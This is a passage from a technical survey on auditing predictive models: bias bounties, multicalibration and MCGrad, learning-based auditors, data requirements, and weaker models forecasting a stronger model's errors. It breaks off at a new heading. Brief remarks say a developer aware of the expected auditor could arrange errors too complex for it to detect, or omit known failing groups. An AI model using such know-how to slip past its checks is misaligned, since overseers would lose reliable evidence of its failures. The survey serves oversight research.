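Whether people can name the groups that matter is partly an empirical question. A bias bounty pays outsiders to report groups on which a model performs badly, just as software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Twitter held one in 2021 for its image-cropping algorithm, and human judges assessed the written submissions.

Globus-Harris and colleagues designed a bounty whose submissions can be judged automatically. Each participant submits a group together with a model that performs better on it than the current one. The new model is needed to show that improvement is possible, since any model may have a high error on some groups, such as blurred photographs. The organiser tests the submission on held-out data. If the improvement multiplied by the group's share of the population is large enough, the new model replaces the current one for that group.

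With a threshold of ε, every accepted submission lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, so there can be at most 2/ε of them. The correction procedure for circuits had to stop for much the same reason. The organiser can therefore cap the prize money in advance. Because groups overlap, an update for one may undo an earlier gain for another. The procedure checks for this and, where necessary, goes back to an earlier version of the model for the affected group. Nobody has to list the groups beforehand, and the amount of held-out data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

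Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the idea in an undergraduate course, with 83 students in 36 teams. Nearly all of the most successful teams combined human judgement or manual data analysis with automated search, and they reduced error more than teams that used purely algorithmic methods.

One of the best teams submitted 15 successful groups and reduced the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. Its first two groups were men and women, who make up the whole population, so these two updates replaced the original model. They account for 97% of the improvement. The other 13 groups together lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points. The team found three of these manually, including people over 62, and those three contributed about a third of that gain. Automated search found the other ten, which were mostly occupations, such as estate agents and office clerks.

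These later gains are too small to show much about people's ability to name groups. The course also left out the safeguards against overfitting to the held-out data, so some of the gains may not be real. The comparison between teams is better evidence for human involvement, though Globus-Harris and colleagues report it only informally.

Who runs the bounty also matters. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes concerns that companies that run their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to use the results. It also describes calls for community ownership. The same conflict arises when a developer publishes a list of groups, because a developer who knows which groups the model fails on can leave them out.

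### Putting a model's errors into words

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They showed 15 computer science students 20 photographs from each of 12 sets. For each set, the students described the group on which an image-recognition model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had assembled some of the sets by grouping similar photographs in which the model often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. Other sets held randomly selected mistakes by the model, as a baseline.

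Johnson and colleagues then collected photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on its photographs was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs for this check, and 51% of those were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline, but only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant.

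Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be right. For the two algorithms, descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms are designed to select errors. For example, ten photographs of skis at dusk that the model missed suggest a problem with dusk, even if the model succeeds on hundreds of others.

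The participants also disagreed with one another. Three people saw each set, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the sets from the two algorithms. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. A list of groups therefore depends heavily on who writes it, which is a good reason not to rely on one overseer's list. Combining several people's lists requires little extra data, and tests on new cases can eliminate the wrong guesses, but testing can't add a group that nobody thought of.

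### Correcting predictions for named groups

Even when people agree on a list of groups, the model may already do well on them. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors, multiracial people and black women. They compared the largest calibration error in any group after ordinary training, after standard recalibration that ignores groups, and after explicit correction for the groups.

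For simple neural networks on tabular data, explicit correction did not help. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated for the named groups too. Platt scaling, which fits a single curve to a model's scores and ignores groups, sometimes did nearly as well as the group-specific algorithms. Explicit correction helped poorly calibrated models and large vision and language models, but it was very sensitive to its settings and worked best with large amounts of data.

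A guarantee for 20 demographic groups is often easy to obtain, because ordinary training nearly provides it. This benefits those groups, but we learn little from a model passing these checks about how it treats other groups. The program that gives every patient 0.5 is calibrated overall and for men, women, younger patients and older patients, and its errors appear only in the intersections of sex and age.

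Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta (2025) found in *MCGrad* that engineers often struggle to specify groups at all. They may not have settled on a set of groups, the definitions may change with law or policy, or they may just want a more accurate model. With MCGrad, they only need to list features, such as age and country. An algorithm then fits a series of small decision trees to find regions of these features where the predictions are wrong, and corrects them. The trees also use the current prediction as a feature, so the algorithm can find errors that occur only at certain prediction values, as multicalibration requires. The procedure repeats with the corrected predictions and stops when another round would increase the error on held-out data.

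Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On another internal platform, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of more than 120 models. These results look much better than those of Hansen and colleagues on tabular data. One reason may be that MCGrad can find its own groups, but the amount of data probably matters too, since multicalibration algorithms easily overfit small datasets.

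With MCGrad, people still choose the features but no longer choose the groups. A developer can publish the choice of features and others can contest it, but the group affected by a failure may be harder to describe than "women over 80".

### Hidden miscalibration in language models

Free text has no columns for age or country, so even a list of features is hard to write. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched for groups without naming groups or features. They studied the confidence of 12 language models on four benchmarks, including medical exam questions and pairs of answers that people had compared.

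Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method learns to place two inputs close together when the language model tends to make the same kind of calibration error on both, then averages the errors of neighbouring inputs. An input belongs to an overconfident region if the model's confidence near it is too high by more than 0.05 on average, and to an underconfident region if the confidence is too low by the same margin. They learned the regions from training data and measured the calibration error within them on separate test cases.

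In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the error over all test cases. Ordinary checks miss such groups because overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others, not because the groups are small. In those 18 combinations, the worse region contained 41% of the test cases on average.

Qwen3-8B, for example, looked only moderately miscalibrated overall when predicting which of two answers a person preferred. Checking the dataset's "helpful" and "harmless" questions separately did not reveal the two regions. A detailed list of topics might have come closer to revealing them than these two labels did. In several model families, however, the errors varied more across inputs as the models grew, so a list that is adequate for a small model may not be adequate for a larger one.

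The regions were useful even without names. Adjusting the model's confidence locally reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions, whereas methods that used only the confidence score often made well-calibrated cases worse. But the method does not explain why a region is miscalibrated, so an overseer gets better probabilities but may not get a description of the group that others could understand or dispute.

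## Checkers as simple learning algorithms

A learning algorithm can look for groups, so nobody has to name them. The algorithm receives past cases with the predictor's error on each, and tries to predict the errors. If it can do this on new cases, the errors follow a pattern, and that pattern is a test the predictor fails. Kim and colleagues call such an algorithm the auditor. In their experiments, it was no more complex than a linear regression or a small decision tree.

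Modelling a checker as a simple learning algorithm is attractive because a real checker can carry out the search. An overseer with a laptop can fit a regression, and so can a weaker model, whereas nobody can run every circuit of a million gates or foresee every group worth listing. The auditor needs only the predictor's outputs and a modest number of labelled cases. Kim and colleagues also assume nothing about where the predictor came from, so someone may even have built it to mistreat one group while looking accurate overall.

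### Passing an audit

The error on a case is the prediction minus the outcome, f(x) − y. A patient who survives after a prediction of 0.6 contributes −0.4, and one who dies contributes 0.6. The auditor A takes a sample of cases with their errors and returns a function h, which gives every possible case a number between −1 and 1. The predictor passes the audit by A with tolerance α if, on average over new cases,

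E[h(x) × (f(x) − y)] ≤ α

The earlier program, which gives everyone 0.6 when 80% of group one and 40% of group two survive, has an average error of −0.2 in group one and 0.2 in group two. An auditor that returns −1 for group one and 1 for group two gets an average product of 0.2, the largest advantage any test could have. A regression instead returns its best estimates of the errors, −0.2 and 0.2, so its average product is only 0.04. With α = 0.1, the program fails the first audit and passes the second, although both auditors found the same pattern. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing the product by the root mean square of the auditor's output, h, which gives 0.2 for both.

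Passing an audit is a weaker guarantee than multiaccuracy, because the audit covers only the function that A returned, while multiaccuracy covers every test in a class. The two are equivalent only if A reliably finds one of the best tests in the class.

### Multiaccuracy Boost

When a predictor fails an audit, the function h also gives a way to correct it. Kim and colleagues use it this way in a procedure called Multiaccuracy Boost. The procedure first splits the cases into those to which the original classifier assigns a probability above one half and the rest. In each round it takes a fresh sample and fits the auditor three times, once to the errors on all cases and once to the errors in each part. It keeps the function with the largest average product. If that product is at most α, it stops. Otherwise it multiplies the predictions in the relevant part by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a small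 step size, and rescales the results to probabilities. This lowers predictions where h is positive, because they were too high there, and raises them where h is negative.

The division into parts lets a simple auditor look at false alarms and missed cases separately, since the classifier may make these errors for different reasons. It also helps the corrected classifier keep the original's accuracy.

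As with the correction procedure for circuits, every round lowers a loss by a minimum amount, so the rounds must end. Here the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to what happened. The number of rounds is at most a constant times the initial loss divided by α², so a predictor that starts out accurate needs fewer. Each round uses roughly d/α² labelled cases, where d measures how varied the auditor's possible tests are, so the total number of labelled cases grows as d/α⁴.

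In a faster version, the auditor fits the derivative of the loss instead of the plain error, which gives confident mistakes much more weight. For example, if a patient survives, the derivative is −2 for a prediction of 0.5 and −10 for a prediction of 0.1. When the auditor can learn the derivative well, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/α).

Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the damage the corrections can do. It applies to any group that the auditor checks directly and that makes up at least a share γ of the population. If α is at most β × γ, the group's share of wrong decisions after the procedure is at most three times the original share, plus 4β. For example, if a group makes up a fifth of the population and starts with 2% wrong decisions, the bound for β = 1% allows up to 10% afterwards, and it holds only if α is at most 0.002. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic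 and expect no increase in practice, but their own experiments include a case where the share of wrong decisions rose.

### The face experiments of 2018

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a neural network that classified photographs of faces by gender. They had trained it on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and it correctly classified 98.4% of new pictures from the same collection. The network is old now, but the experiments still show how much a very simple auditor can find.

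The auditor was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its input for each face was a short list of numbers from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures. Race and gender were not among these features, but the correct gender still entered through the errors because gender was the outcome being predicted.

One dataset, which balances gender and skin colour, supplied 855 images for the audit and 415 for the test. The original network misclassified 39.8% of darker-skinned women but only 0.4% of men. Five rounds of correction reduced the error rate for darker-skinned women to 12.5%. Retraining the network's last two layers on the audit images instead, which requires access to its internals, reduced it to 6.8%. The test included about 88 darker-skinned women, so the three rates for them correspond to roughly 35, 11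 and 6 mistakes. The fall from 35 to 11 is far too large to be luck, but the difference between 11 and 6 is less certain. Kim and colleagues also found that the auditor could do better than retraining when audit images were very scarce.

In the other dataset, 79% of the faces were men's, about the same share as in the training collection. The procedure cut the error for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised the error for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. Retraining did equally well for women and raised the error for men only to 1.9%. Kim and colleagues report that the procedure cut the overall error from 5.4% to 4.1%, though their figures for women and men imply about 4.9%. The men's result doesn't contradict the bound on damage, which allows an error of 2.1% plus 4β for a group that starts at 0.7%, but it shows that a correction that helps one group can raise the error for another.

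The choice of features also affected the results. Kim and colleagues repeated the audits using features from the classifier's last two layers instead of the autoencoder's. On both datasets, the autoencoder's features gave the lowest error for women, while the classifier's gave slightly lower error for men. For darker-skinned women in the balanced dataset, the errors were 12.5% with the autoencoder and 13.6% and 17.0% with the two layers, a difference of only one to four faces. A plausible explanation is that a network trained to classify gender discards information about skin colour, whereas an autoencoder must keep it to reconstruct the image.

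An auditor's function can also help people understand a failure, because it scores every image by how wrong the prediction seems to be. In the first round, the images with the strongest scores were all of women and those with the weakest were of men in suits, which suggests that the network treated suits as a sign of a man. In the second round, the strongest scores all went to darker-skinned women, a group that nobody had described to the auditor but that a person can recognise from a few pictures.

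The method also worked on tables of personal data. Kim and colleagues predicted who earned more than $50,000, removing race and gender from the data and using a decision tree of depth five as the auditor. With 3,017 audit cases, the overall error fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. Training a separate network for each combination of race and gender on the same cases gave an error of 19.7%, even though this method used the attributes that the auditor lacked. The audit cases were too few to train good networks from scratch but enough to improve an existing one.

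### Auditing is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues prove that an algorithm for either auditing or learning can be turned into an algorithm for the other. In their setting, a classifier accepts or rejects people, and the auditor looks for a group whose acceptance rate is far from the overall rate. The gap is weighted by the group's share of the population, as a group's error is in the distinguishing advantage. The matching learning problem is to predict the classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes.

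Suppose that a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. The group's weighted gap is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06, and the classifier accepts 42.5% of everyone else. A rule that predicts acceptance for the group and rejection for everyone else is right for 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.575 = 62% of applicants, which is 12 percentage points better than a coin toss. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions with 62% accuracy, either the people it predicts will be accepted or the remaining people form a group with a weighted gap of at least 0.06. An algorithm that finds such groups can therefore find such rules, and vice versa.

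The learning side of this equivalence is weak agnostic learning. Whenever some rule in the class beats random guessing by ε, the algorithm has to find one that beats it by a smaller amount ε′. No rule in the class needs to be exactly right. Kearns and colleagues prove the equivalence for acceptance rates and false positive rates, not for multiaccuracy. But auditing for multiaccuracy is also a learning problem, since the auditor has to find a function that correlates with the predictor's errors.

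Because of this equivalence, hardness results from learning theory also apply to auditing. Under standard assumptions, there are populations on which no polynomial-time auditor can succeed, even for simple classes such as all groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes, or all groups of people whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some cutoff.

A small change to the class can make the problem easy. If the test is the weighted sum itself, with a limit on the size of the weights, the best weights are proportional to the average product of each attribute with the error, and a computer can calculate them directly. This is close to ridge regression. However, a group with a sharp cutoff may correlate only weakly with any weighted sum.

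The hardness results concern worst-case populations. In practice, logistic regression, boosting and neural networks often learn rules that are hard to learn in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues' equivalence between learning and auditing holds for each population separately, so a heuristic that can learn on a particular dataset can also audit on it. They used a heuristic auditor based on linear regression to train classifiers on data about crime in US communities, aiming for similar false positive rates in every group that a cutoff on 18 protected attributes could define.

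### Patterns that a learner misses

If a heuristic auditor returns a test, anyone can confirm the failure by averaging over new cases, regardless of how the auditor found the test. But a failing test may still exist even if the auditor returns nothing.

For example, a linear regression on sex and age group finds no pattern in the errors of the program that gives every patient a survival probability of 0.5. In that population, women under 60 and men of 60 or over all survived, and everyone else died. The regression gives both features a weight of zero because the average error is zero among women, men, younger patients and older patients. With one extra feature indicating whether a patient belongs to either surviving group, it could predict every error exactly.

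A decision tree with two levels of splits can express this pattern without the extra feature. But the usual algorithms build trees greedily, one split at a time, and may keep a split only if it reduces the error enough. Splitting on sex or age alone doesn't reduce the error at all, so the algorithm can stop before making any split. In a real sample, chance differences might lead it to split on sex anyway, and the next split would then reveal the pattern. The class therefore contains the right test, but whether the learner finds it depends partly on chance.

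Kim and colleagues accept that an auditor cannot identify mistakes that are too complicated for it. But they take their results to suggest that, in many realistic settings, an efficient algorithm can identify the groups on which a classifier errs. This is encouraging for ordinary models whose training data contained too few people from some group. It offers little reassurance about a model whose developer knows which auditor to expect, because the developer could arrange the errors in a pattern too complicated for that auditor to identify. An overseer can get some idea of what an auditor can detect by altering the predictions for a group she chooses and checking whether the auditor detects the change.

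### The cost in data

The amount of data that an audit needs depends on how varied the auditor's tests are. A regression has infinitely many possible weights, so this variety can't be measured by counting tests. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove that the right measure for no-access OI is the fat-shattering dimension of the class, which is roughly the largest number of cases on which the tests can produce every possible pattern of clearly high and clearly low values. The data needed to learn a predictor that passes the class grows with this dimension, and no method can avoid that when nothing is assumed about Nature. A regression on a few features with bounded weights has a low dimension, so learning to pass its tests takes less data than learning to pass those of a class of very large circuits.

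Multicalibration requires more cases, because the predictor has to be unbiased at every prediction value within every group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many are needed, up to logarithmic factors. It measures the error in a group by adding up the sizes of the biases at all prediction values, each weighted by how often that value occurs. Getting this error below ε in every group takes about ε⁻³ cases, compared with about ε⁻² for ordinary calibration.

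| | Growth | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration over the whole population | ε⁻² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, best possible | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, several methods from 2022 and 2023 | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 10 million | 100 trillion |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so real requirements are higher, but the proportions show how much the theory has improved. The number of cases must grow as 1/ε³ even in a simple example where the chance of the outcome rises along a single scale, because a small family of groups can force the predictor to get this chance right at about 1/ε separate points, and each point needs about 1/ε² cases.

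When the number of groups is fixed, the second power is enough. With k groups, people fall into at most 2ᵏ cells according to which groups they belong to, and the predictor can use the average outcome in each cell. But the number of possible cells grows from eight with three groups to about a million with twenty, and with that many cells the cubic rate needs much less data at any realistic tolerance.

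The cubic rate originally required a predictor that uses randomness, so two patients with identical files could receive different probabilities. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, report that Noarov and Roth have since reached the same rate without randomness. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed for statistics that build on one another, as a variance builds on a mean. With k levels, the bound grows as ε⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ plus ε⁻² times the logarithm of the number of groups. When the tolerance ε is already small, adding groups therefore raises this bound much less than tightening the tolerance further.

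### What a finished search certifies

Boosting runs an auditor many times, and the final predictor may pass tests that the auditor never tried. Ye and Li distinguish the audited class, which the auditor searches in every round, from the class of tests on which the final predictor is multicalibrated.

The second class is usually larger because correlations add up. If the errors have a correlation of at most α with each of two tests, they have a correlation of at most 2α with the sum of the two. In the ideal case, where boosting continues until nothing is left to find, the predictor passes every test that sums of audited tests can approximate. With a fixed list of groups, this adds only weighted combinations of those groups. If the auditor instead uses rules with a single cutoff, such as "over 62", a sum of k rules can take a different value in each of k + 1 age ranges. The certified class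 then includes every pattern of errors by age, even one that affects only patients between 40 and 45.

Single cutoffs still don't cover combinations of attributes. Any sum of a function of sex and a function of age has zero correlation with the errors of the program that gives everyone 0.5. The auditor needs trees with at least two levels to certify combinations of two attributes.

In practice, boosting stops after finitely many rounds, and what it certifies then depends on how well the auditor searches. Ye and Li's weak-learning condition requires the auditor to find, in each round, a test whose correlation is at least a fraction κ of the largest in the certified class, with all tests scaled to the same size. If the auditor finds nothing above α, no test of that size in the class can exceed α/κ. With α = 0.01, an auditor that always achieves half of the best correlation certifies a tolerance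 of 0.02, and one that achieves a tenth certifies only 0.1. In Ye and Li's bound, the number of rounds needed to come within a given distance of the final loss also grows with 1/κ².

A failed search is not enough to calculate κ, which also requires knowing the best test. The greedy tree that stops before its first split has a κ of zero, since it finds nothing when a correlation of 0.5 is available. An audit of a perfect predictor would also find nothing, so the result alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

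Multicalibration boosting also has to check each prediction value. In 2023, Globus-Harris and others proposed sorting the cases into bins by their current prediction, fitting a learner within each bin to reduce the squared error, and replacing the bin's predictions if the error falls. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain that this makes the result sensitive to bin width, because a learner cannot generalise from a bin with too few cases. They analyse the alternative that MCGrad introduced, which gives the learner the current prediction as an extra feature instead of sorting the cases into bins.

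In their analysis, such a learner must be able to add any multiple of a test b to the current prediction, where the mean square of b is at most 1. If b has a correlation of c with the errors, adding the right multiple lowers the squared error by at least c². So once no available change lowers the squared error by more than α, every such correlation is at most √α, and the predictor is multiaccurate. For multicalibration, the learner must also be able to apply a change only where the current prediction falls in a given interval.

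The learner's flexibility strongly affects how long boosting must continue. To reach a multicalibration error of 0.1 with 20 intervals, a learner that can change only one interval at a time must continue until the possible improvement in squared error is about 0.000006. A learner that can raise the predictions in some intervals and lower them in others at once can stop when the possible improvement is 0.0025. But a more flexible learner also needs more data to avoid fitting noise, so using many intervals still makes learning harder. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that the final predictions must still be rounded to a finite set of values, because otherwise tiny differences between predictions can leave a large calibration error.

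### MCGrad at production scale

MCGrad, the tree-based method from Meta, produces more than a million corrected predictions per second. Tax and colleagues compared it with other methods on 11 public datasets. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large collection of groups, which a program had generated from the features. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, a competing tree method by 12%, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm by 1%. Isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve to the scores and ignores groups, reduced it by 10%.

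The last two methods work from a list of groups, so a test on unlisted groups favours MCGrad. Tax and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on short lists of named groups. MCGrad reduced the measure by 54%, the competing tree method by 51%, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm by 36%. MCGrad saw only the features that define these groups, while the other two received the groups themselves. For an overseer who cares mainly about named groups, an automatic search seems to lose little or nothing.

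The gains varied with the dataset. On the largest, with 3.2 million people, MCGrad removed 93% of the measured miscalibration. On the smallest, with about 11,000, it removed 3%, though the evidence of miscalibration there was already weak. Four of the census datasets needed between 20 and 35 rounds, and on six of the 11 datasets, stopping after one round left more than twice as much measured miscalibration as the full run. MCGrad's speed does not depend on the number of groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while the two methods that need a list of groups took about 1,300 and 5,000.

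Overfitting is a particular risk when the current prediction is also a feature. A sample may contain no positive outcomes among the cases with the lowest predictions. A tree can then improve its training score by pushing those predictions to zero. MCGrad prevents this by requiring more cases in a branch when their predictions are close to 0 or 1.

In production, MCGrad improved the log loss (the cross-entropy used by Multiaccuracy Boost) of 89% of 120 models in one period and 80% of 65 models in another. But in the worst tenth of models, the calibration error rose by at least 8% in the first period and 26% in the second. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the failures and attributed most of those to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations. They also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse if the population changes later. Likewise, an audit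 on last year's patients guarantees little about next year's if the hospital has started to admit a different kind of patient.

MCGrad's stopping rule leaves a model unchanged if the first round would raise the loss on held-out data. This suits engineers, who according to Tax and colleagues will not accept any loss of performance, but it makes an unchanged model weak evidence of multicalibration. Correcting an error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 1% of the population lowers the average squared error by only 0.0004, and a little overfitting elsewhere can outweigh that gain. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also note that the theory MCGrad's developers gave for it guarantees calibration on average over a family of tests, so it allows large errors on a few of them.

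MCGrad's default settings also limit what it can find. Each tree has at most five leaves, and so at most four splits, which means it can combine at most four features. Suppose the sex-and-age example instead had five independent, evenly split attributes coded as 0 or 1, and a patient survived exactly when an even number of them equaled 1. A program that predicts 0.5 for everyone would be wrong by 0.5 about every patient, but its errors would be uncorrelated with any tree of this size or any sum of such trees.

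## Weaker models that predict a stronger model's errors

A weaker AI model can audit a stronger one by forecasting its loss, a measure of how badly it does, on each case. The auditors in the last section, such as ridge regressions, looked for predictions that were too high or too low, whereas a loss predictor forecasts only the size of the loss. Users often want this forecast anyway, to decide which cases to send to a person or a better model. Gollakota and colleagues show when a useful forecast is possible and what it implies about the stronger model.

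### The predictor's estimate of its own loss

Squared loss is (y − p)², where p is the predicted probability and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. If a patient's predicted probability of survival is 0.8, the loss is 0.04 if she survives and 0.64 if she dies. If the prediction is right, 80% of such patients survive, and the average loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. In general, the average loss when the prediction is right is p(1 − p). Any predictor's probabilities therefore give a forecast of its own loss, which is the average loss on outcomes simulated from those probabilities.

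Now suppose that only 60% of these patients survive. The true expected loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, so the self-estimate is too low by 0.12. A loss predictor that forecasts 0.28 does better. Its gain is the amount by which it lowers the mean squared error of the loss forecasts, which here is 0.12² = 0.0144. (Gollakota and colleagues call this the loss predictor's advantage, but it is not the distinguishing advantage.)

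What a loss predictor can find depends on what it sees:

| Loss predictor | What it sees | What a gain reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | The prediction | A failure of calibration |
| Input-aware | The prediction and the input | A failure of multicalibration |
| Representation-aware | Also a representation of the case, such as a network's activations | A failure of multicalibration on groups that the representation helps define |

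For example, suppose half of the patients who receive a prediction of 0.8 always survive and the other half survive 60% of the time. Overall, 80% survive and the average loss is 0.16, so a prediction-only loss predictor can't improve on the self-estimate. An input-aware loss predictor that can distinguish the halves forecasts a loss of 0.04 for the first and 0.28 for the second, and its gain is again 0.0144.

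### Why a better forecast exposes a failed test

The theorem that links loss prediction to multicalibration rests on a short calculation. For squared loss, the error of the self-estimate is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

This is the predictor's own error, y − p, multiplied by a number that depends only on the prediction. Other proper losses, which are lowest on average when the prediction equals the true rate, have the same form with a different multiplier.

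Suppose a loss predictor changes the self-estimate by an amount δ, which can vary from case to case. Its gain is

2 × E[δ(1 − 2p)(y − p)] − E[δ²]

The second term can only reduce the gain, so if the gain is α, the average in the first term must be at least α/2. The function δ(1 − 2p) therefore correlates with the predictor's errors, which is a multicalibration failure. In the example with a true rate of 0.6, δ is 0.12 and 1 − 2p is −0.6, so the function equals −0.072. The average error is −0.2, so the product is 0.0144, which is small only because the function's values are small.

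Conversely, suppose an auditor has found a function δ, with values between −1 and 1, for which E[δ(1 − 2p)(y − p)] equals some positive β. Adding βδ to the self-estimate gives a loss predictor with a gain of at least 2β² − β² = β². This is the argument used to correct predictors in the section on circuits, applied to loss forecasts. With a prediction of 0.8 and a true rate of 0.6, δ = −1 makes the expectation negative, but δ = 1 gives β = 0.12, and the new forecast is 0.28, exactly the expected loss.

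Under the theorem, a loss predictor's gain of 0.01 over the self-estimate implies a multicalibration failure of at least 0.005, but a failure of 0.01 guarantees a gain of only 0.0001. Finding almost no gain is therefore weaker evidence of multicalibration than it may seem. Still, the theorem gives auditors a simple test: fit any regression to the losses and check whether it beats the self-estimate on new cases.

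Gollakota and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a good enough learner for a class of loss predictors can produce a single predictor that estimates its own loss nearly as well as the best loss predictor in the class. This holds for every proper loss that changes smoothly with the prediction, so users who care about different losses of this kind don't need to train a loss predictor for each one.

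### The blind spot at one half

When the prediction p is 0.5, the multiplier 1 − 2p is zero. The squared loss is then 0.25 whatever the outcome, so the self-estimate is always right. In the sex-and-age example, the program that gave every patient 0.5 was off by 0.5 for everyone, but its estimate of its own squared loss was exactly right. No loss predictor could have improved on that estimate, even one given the patients' sex and age.

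Errors in predictions near 0.5 are also hard to detect this way. If the true rate differs from the prediction by 0.2, the expected loss changes by 0.18 when the prediction is 0.95 but by only 0.02 when it is 0.55.

Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. Cross-entropy doesn't help, because it also treats the two outcomes symmetrically. But an auditor can add 0.5 to the squared loss whenever a patient survives, which moves the blind spot to 0.75. At a prediction of 0.5, the loss is then 0.75 for survivors and 0.25 for the others, while the self-estimate is 0.5. A loss predictor given sex and age can then forecast every loss exactly.

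### What a model's activations add

Suppose the auditor also sees the activations of the network that made the prediction. These contain no new facts about the patient, because the network computed them from the same input, and an auditor with enough computing power could repeat the computation.

A weaker auditor can't repeat the stronger model's computation, so the stronger model's activations can help it. For example, a network that reads X-rays may compute in its middle layers how irregular the edge of a tumour is. A linear regression can't extract this number from raw pixels, but it can use the number if given it. Representations from outside the network, by contrast, may include facts that can't be computed from the input.

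Some networks have a second output that forecasts their own loss. Segment Anything, for example, outlines objects in images and forecasts how good each outline is. For ordinary classification, the theorem implies that by the end of training, either the second output adds little to the self-estimate or the first output still has correctable errors. During training, the second output may help by revealing where multicalibration fails.

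Gollakota and colleagues tested only input-aware loss predictors. They used two tabular datasets, on credit card defaults and bank marketing, with 13 and 15 subgroups. They trained six types of base model and four types of loss predictor, and measured multicalibration by the worst calibration error in any subgroup. Loss predictors gained more when the base model was less multicalibrated. Decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes models were poorly calibrated, and loss predictors gained most in the subgroups with the largest calibration errors. Logistic regressions, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated, and loss predictors gained almost nothing on them. These results fit the theory, but the base models were small, and none of the loss predictors was clearly weaker than its base model.

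Researchers also call a model that forecasts another system's performance an assessor. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, note that an assessor needs only the input and a description of the system, so it can make its forecast before the system runs. On twenty tabular problems, they found that training an assessor on the same loss it had to forecast was not always best. To forecast squared or absolute errors, for example, it often helped to train on a loss that levels off for large errors and then convert the forecasts. This may be because the largest errors are mostly due to chance, which no assessor can learn to predict.

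### Predicting whether a language model is right

When a language model answers a question, its confidence is a prediction of whether the answer is correct. A second model can forecast correctness directly. If its forecasts have a lower squared error than the first model's confidence, the difference between the forecasts and the confidence correlates with the errors in that confidence, by the same argument as for loss predictors. Unlike a loss predictor, the second model can also detect errors when the confidence is 0.5, because it forecasts the outcome and not the loss.

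A model may be no better than another model at predicting whether its own answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. Llama3-70B's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen2.5-72B's were 78.2% accurate. These results are weak evidence by themselves, since Llama3-70B gets about 78% of the questions right and always predicting "correct" would do as well. But Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other settings. When the forecasters could read the answers, Qwen2.5-72B was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for two smaller models that learned to predict their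 own or each other's behaviour.

If models have little private knowledge of their own correctness, a smaller model can learn to predict it from past results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It then predicted whether Gemma3-27B's answers were correct with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for a copy trained only on Gemma's answers and 78.8% for always predicting "correct". AUROC is a more informative measure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing. The AUROC was 0.865 for the model trained on all eight models' answers and 0.811 for the copy trained only on Gemma's. The small model's AUROC was also 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence.

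The small model transferred less well to other datasets, but after recalibration on 5% of a new dataset, it matched the accuracy and calibration of a model trained on that dataset. So an overseer who uses such an auditor on a new kind of task still needs some graded answers.

### Reading the stronger model's activations

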